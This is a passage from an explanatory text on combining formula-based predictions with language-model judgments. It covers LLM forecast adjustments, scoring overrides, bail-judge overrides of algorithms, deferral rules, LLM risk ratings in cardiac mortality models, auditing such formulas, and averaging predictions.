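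With this memory, the adjusted forecasts beat the base forecasts on all seven datasets. For Austrian electricity demand, the adjustments lowered the mean squared error by 17% with the memory but raised it by 16% without.

Kwon and colleagues also gave the outside variables directly to the forecasting model and then repeated the comparison with one variable mistimed by 12 hours.

| Mean squared error | Base forecast | Adjusted by GPT-5 mini | Variables given to the forecasting model |
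|---|---|---|---|
| Nordic prices | 25.1 | 19.7 | 15.9 |
| Nordic prices, one variable mistimed | 25.1 | 21.5 | 25.0 |
| German prices | 224 | 159 | 73 |
| German prices, one variable mistimed | 224 | 186 | 196 |

When the variables were reliable, including them in the formula worked much better than having a language model correct for their absence. The adjustments did better when a variable was unreliable. Some adjustments still went in the wrong direction or made an accurate forecast worse, even though similar past cases supported them.

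### Scoring the overridden cases twice

A researcher can test whether overrides help by keeping both predictions for each overridden case and scoring them once the outcomes are known. The other cases can be left out because their prediction is the same either way.

Suppose the formula estimates a 20% risk of death for each of 40 patients, and the language model raises each estimate to 80%. The table shows the average Brier score (lower is better) for three possible results.

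| Deaths among the 40 | Formula (20%) | Override (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 (60%) | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 20 (50%) | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 12 (30%) | 0.22 | 0.46 |

With 12 deaths, the model correctly put these patients' risk above 20%, but its estimate was much too high, and the override made the predictions worse. A smaller adjustment, to 30%, would have scored 0.21. The tester should score upward and downward overrides separately, since one kind may help and the other hurt. Forty cases is also a small sample. With 24 deaths, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 75%.

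The test is harder when the decision determines which outcomes anyone can see. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large American city who could overrule an algorithm's advice to release or detain a defendant. Nobody knows whether a detained defendant would have missed court or committed a crime if released, so the researchers estimated these outcomes using the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. They also compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that leniency alone would not make a judge count as a worse predictor.

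The results support Meehl's warning. Overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70% did no better than random overrides. The less accurate judges gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing that someone else had been arrested for a violent crime while on release. The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm, apparently by using relevant information it lacked.

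An override can also change the outcome. In Georgia, parole officers can place someone under closer supervision than a risk score recommends. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) reports that 55% of people whom officers placed under closer supervision in this way were rearrested within three years, compared with 62% of those for whom officers followed the score. The paper concludes that closer supervision reduced reoffending. If so, the officers may have judged the risk correctly and then lowered it, even though their overrides look wrong when scored as predictions of higher risk.

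A language model's overrides are easier to test because a builder can run the model on old files, or log its overrides for new cases without showing them to anyone. Withholding the log is hard to justify if it might contain an urgent warning about a patient.

### Referring the case to a person

A system can also leave the exceptions to a person, but it has to choose which cases to refer. Many systems refer the cases where the formula's prediction is least certain. This rule misses broken-leg cases, because the formula still gives a high probability that the professor will go to the cinema. To catch them, the rule also has to take the text into account.

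Kondadadi and Ortega (2026), in *L2D-Clinical*, tested a similar rule that refers cases to another model instead of a person. BioBERT, a small model trained on medical text, classified sentences by whether they described harm from a drug. A logistic regression then used BioBERT's uncertainty and each sentence's wording to decide whether to pass the sentence to GPT-5-nano.

| Method | F1 on 500 sentences |
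|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano alone | 0.765 |
| BioBERT alone | 0.911 |
| 7% of sentences referred at random | 0.903 |
| Referral based on a fixed uncertainty cut-off | 0.921 |
| 7% referred by the regression | 0.928 |

GPT-5-nano was much worse overall, but it improved the result on well-chosen sentences. However, only about 35 sentences were referred, and the uncertainty cut-off alone could have produced more than half of the gain over BioBERT.

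Referring cases to people can bring larger gains but takes more work. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) reports 97.5% accuracy on chest X-rays, compared with 92.3% for the best alternative, a person with AI guidance. The system referred 38% of the cases, more than many hospitals could handle. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) adds that a clinic would have to set the threshold before use, recheck it as its patients change, and decide who reviews the referred cases. The reviewers may also make the same mistakes as the bail judges.

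### An overall rating as one more variable

Another way to include unlisted facts is to ask the language model for an overall rating and enter it into the formula. The rating can reflect anything in the note, and its weight is fitted to past outcomes. If the rating is as uninformative as the overall ratings of Einhorn's pathologists, its weight should be close to zero.

*Paging Dr. GPT* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 14,011 patients who left hospital alive after their first admission to a heart intensive care unit. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read each patient's discharge summary and rated the risk of death, the risk of readmission and overall health, each from 1 to 100. The hospital record supplied another 70 variables, including age, diagnoses, blood tests and severity scores. Penalised logistic regressions combined the variables and were fitted to 70% of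 the patients and tested on the rest.

| AUC | 70 record variables | Three ratings | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within one year | 82.9% | 86.6% | 88.6% |
| Death within 90 days | 84.3% | 86.4% | 88.4% |
| Readmission within 90 days | 66.6% | 71.1% | 72.0% |

Adding the ratings to the record variables raised the AUC by an average of 5.1 percentage points. When the formula used only the record variables, 58% of the 2.5% of test patients it ranked at highest risk, about 105 people, died within a year. When it also used the ratings, 78% of the patients in its top 2.5% died within a year. In a broader group of heart patients, the ratings alone only matched the record variables, but using both improved predictions of death by two to four points.

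The risk-of-death rating alone had an AUC of 0.82 for death within a year. This is also the AUC of GPT-4o-mini's direct prediction, because a regression on one rating leaves the patients in the same order. The direct prediction was about as good as the formula based on the record, and adding the other two ratings with fitted weights raised the AUC to 0.866.

Anderson and colleagues then read the notes of patients whose predicted risk rose most when the ratings were added. These notes mentioned palliative care, stopping treatment or refusing invasive procedures. Predicted risk fell most for patients whose notes described major operations that had gone well, such as the removal of a cancer that had spread. None of the 70 record variables covers a decision to stop treatment, so a formula using only those variables cannot include it, as in the broken-leg example.

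This doesn't show that the variable has to be an overall rating. An early version of the prompt asked about each organ system, and the three overall questions gave equally good predictions. But questions about the heart, lungs and kidneys would also miss a decision to stop treatment. A direct question, "Does the note record a decision to limit treatment?", might capture much of the same information, and a reviewer could check the answer against the note. The study doesn't report testing such a question.

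Discharge summaries raise the problem of hindsight leakage. The study avoids the worst form by leaving out patients who died in hospital. A summary is a fair source for a prediction made on the day of discharge, but not for one made at admission, and a summary that a doctor finishes or amends later may mention events that happened after the patient left. A high risk score caused by the words "palliative care" is also of little use to a hospital that wants to identify patients who might benefit from such care.

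The ratings were also coarse. GPT-4o-mini rated the risk of death on a scale of 1 to 100, but it gave over 99% of patients one of eight values (10, 20, 30, 50, 60, 70, 75 or 80). Some of the benefit of combining the ratings with the record may come from separating patients who share a value. A hospital can't set a fine cut-off on the rating alone, because patients with the same value all fall on the same side of it.

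Notes don't always improve predictions much. In *Operation-aware Multimodal Clinical Decision Support System for ICU Discharge Risk Assessment* (2026), adding them to a neural network that already used structured records raised the AUC only from 0.825 to 0.826.

### Auditing a formula that contains a verdict

An auditor can still trace part of a prediction when one variable is an overall rating. Take this invented formula:

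log-odds = −4.0 + 0.6 × metastatic cancer + 0.04 × risk rating

For a patient with metastatic cancer and a rating of 75, the log-odds are −0.4 and the risk is 40%. With a rating of 30, the risk would be 10%. The auditor can see that the rating accounts for the difference of 30 percentage points, but not which words in the note produced the rating. The rating therefore has all the auditing problems of a direct prediction, including sensitivity to irrelevant cues.

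Correcting the other variables also becomes less reliable. Suppose the language model recorded cancer because it misread the note. Changing that variable to "no" removes 0.6 from the log-odds and lowers the risk to 27%. But if the model made the same mistake when it gave the rating, the rating of 75 is too high, and the corrected risk still includes part of the error. The auditor then has to correct the note and run the rating again. Logging a second prediction from a formula fitted without the rating also helps show how far the rating moved the result.

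### Combining scores and whole predictions

*JevRisk* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual roles of code and model to rate bank customers for money-laundering risk. Ordinary code first checks for eight warning signs, such as a cash deposit of $10,000 or more. Jev, a language model that returns the probability that the answer to a question is "yes", then reads the results along with the customer's profile and a summary of their transactions. It gives one probability that the customer's occupation is high-risk and another that the customer is high-risk, and the final score is the product of the two.

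This score had an AUC of 0.923, compared with 0.830 for counting the warning signs. Neither method was trained on labelled customers, so access to labels doesn't explain the gap. However, Jev had more information than the count. The test also used synthetic customers, whose "high risk" labels were the bank's own ratings, not proven crimes.

Multiplying the scores can also hide a decisive fact. A customer with damning transactions (0.95) and a harmless occupation (0.10) scores 0.095, below someone with 0.40 on both questions, who scores 0.16.

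A mixed design can also average two complete predictions. In the study of World Trade Center responders, where predicting the PTSD total directly had worked better than adding up subscales, Kaliosis and colleagues got their best result by averaging GPT-5's direct prediction with that of a smaller model trained on known scores. The average correlated at 0.565 with the responders' own questionnaire totals, compared with 0.42 for the trained model alone and between 0.44 and 0.52 for GPT-5 alone, depending on the prompt.

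A weaker model can improve the average if it makes different errors. If two predictions have the same spread, correlate with the truth at r₁ and r₂, and correlate with each other at c, their average correlates with the truth at

(r₁ + r₂) / √(2(1 + c))

With r₁ = 0.52, r₂ = 0.42 and c = 0.4, this gives 0.56. With c = 0.9 it gives 0.48, which is worse than the better model alone. This is consistent with the study's other findings that averaging very similar models helped little and that the gains shrank once an average included four or more models. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) also found that combining a language model's probability with a betting market's worked better for predicting which words companies would use on earnings calls.

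Averaging improves typical predictions but works badly in cases like the broken leg. If the formula gives the professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema and a language model that has read about the leg gives 2%, the average is 46%. When the two predictions differ that much, it is better to have someone read the file than to average them. Anderson and colleagues found the palliative-care notes by comparing predictions with and without the ratings, and the same comparison can identify cases where the formula assigns a high probability to the wrong outcome.
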